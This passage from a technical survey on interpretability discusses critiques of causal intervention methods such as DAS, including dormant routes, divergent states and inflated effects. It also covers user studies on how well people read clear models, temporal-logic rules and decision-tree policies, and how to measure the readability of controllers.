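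Wu and colleagues' most technical objection is that removing the disconnected part also discredits h₃, the unit that really carries the signal. In their calculation, the output then reaches only 1.8 instead of 5. This depends on a detail of scaling. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1. The arithmetic for both versions is as follows:

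| Direction copied | Output with the full direction | Disconnected part removed, left short | Disconnected part removed, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The test therefore flags both directions or neither, so under either rule it can't distinguish the real route from the dormant one in this network. This result may not carry over to GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs instead of one.

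Makelov and colleagues concede that a different choice of hidden units would make the dormant route in the toy network look like the real one. They recommend applying methods like DAS to the residual stream, where all the information has to pass, and supporting the results with evidence beyond the effect on the output.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, ask instead whether an intervention produces states that never occur naturally. Both interventions in the toy network do, since its natural states all have the form (x, 0, x). The state (1, 0, 5) differs from a natural one only in h₁, which no other part of the network uses, so they would call the divergence harmless. The state (3, 2, 1) activates a dormant unit, which makes the divergence "pernicious". They found that all three common methods they examined,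 including DAS, produced unnatural states.

An unnatural state can also look harmless in one context and change the behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their interventions push a network from its natural states and to repeat the interventions in different contexts. They also trained DAS to stay close to natural states. In a synthetic task, this reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that this lowers but does not eliminate the risk of activating a dormant route.

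Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose copying the whole state at the same place as a reference. This requires no training. On one benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, copying h₁ + h₂ raises the output by 4, copying h₃ raises it by 4, and copying h₁ − h₂ lowers it by 4, for a total increase of 4.

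Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective, which rewards DAS for a larger effect. When they changed the objective to aim for the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. By their standard, the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer is suspect because copying the whole layer didn't help. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. However, the dormant route in the toy network would pass this check, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

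For a small recurrent network, the evaluator can start by copying the entire memory vector, as in the robot example with the arrow. The evaluator needs a learned direction and the extra checks only when testing a claim about part of the memory.

### What readers can do with a clear model

An accurate trace is of little use if its readers draw the wrong conclusions from it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Everyone saw models that behaved identically, but the presentation varied in the number of input features (few or many) and in whether the model's workings were visible (clear) or hidden (black box).

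Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. Participants who could see how the model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect was due to information overload. This last result is the most worrying for an evaluator, because the reason for tracing a decision is often to find mistakes.

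Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested rules of a more formal kind. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements that hold over time. An invented example is

G[0,20] (distance to opponent > 2) and F[0,30] (at the flag)

which requires an agent to stay more than two squares from its opponent for the first 20 steps and to reach the flag at some point in the first 30. A reader could easily approve this rule without noticing that it allows the opponent to catch the agent at step 21.

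Siu and colleagues asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether sets of such rules would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve the rules they read, which made them more accurate on valid rules and less accurate on invalid ones. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education also affected accuracy. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the belief that formal specifications are inherently readable enough for checking a system.

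These tasks differ from reading a trace of one action. A rule in temporal logic permits many behaviours, and the reader has to imagine the dangerous ones. Reading a whole controller is difficult for the same reason. For example, the Refuel rover's trees showed every direction, but the reader had to work out that the directions formed a circle.

*ReShap* (2026) applies such tests to policies. Its 50 participants saw situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man next to a decision tree and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers measured accuracy, response time and, after four trials, trust on a five-point scale. This tests whether people can follow the tree for one step, but not whether they would notice a bad rule in it, which participants in the earlier experiments had trouble doing. A high trust rating would not show that they could spot a bad rule either, since people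 may trust a tree because they can follow it.

### Tree size and number of states

Most research on readable policies measures their size instead of testing them with readers, because counting leaves or states is easy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures readability by the number of leaves and acknowledges that controlled user studies are still needed to validate this measure.

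Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first result supports such measures, since people predicted a clear model's output more easily when it had few features. Their other results count against treating size as a measure of usefulness. So does a finding by Pace and colleagues, whose clinicians gave their highest rating to a tree that barely beat chance.

The number of states can be a misleading measure of size. The three-node controller for *avoid*, for example, has more than 240,000 transition rows. Danesh and colleagues found that a machine with fewer states can also be harder to understand.

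What to count also depends on the reader's task. Suppose two trees have 64 leaves each. One is balanced, so every path has six tests. The other is a chain, where a path can have as many as 63. The trees are the same size, but checking one action can take ten times as much work in the chain. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a study that measures this kind of work directly by having people calculate a model's output by hand, then recalculate it for a changed input.

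| What the reader wants to do | What to count |
|---|---|
| Check one action | tests on its path, plus one memory update |
| Replay a run | tests on all the paths in the run, plus the memory updates |
| Make sure that an action never occurs | all leaves in the trees of every node the controller can reach |
| Notice that a rule is wrong for the task | no count of the controller is enough, because the reader must also know the task |

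For the last of these tasks, an evaluator can plant a fault in a copy of the controller and see whether readers find it. Some controllers should be sound and some faulty, and readers should not know how many of each to expect. If every controller were sound, readers with the bias that Siu and colleagues observed would get a perfect score by approving everything.
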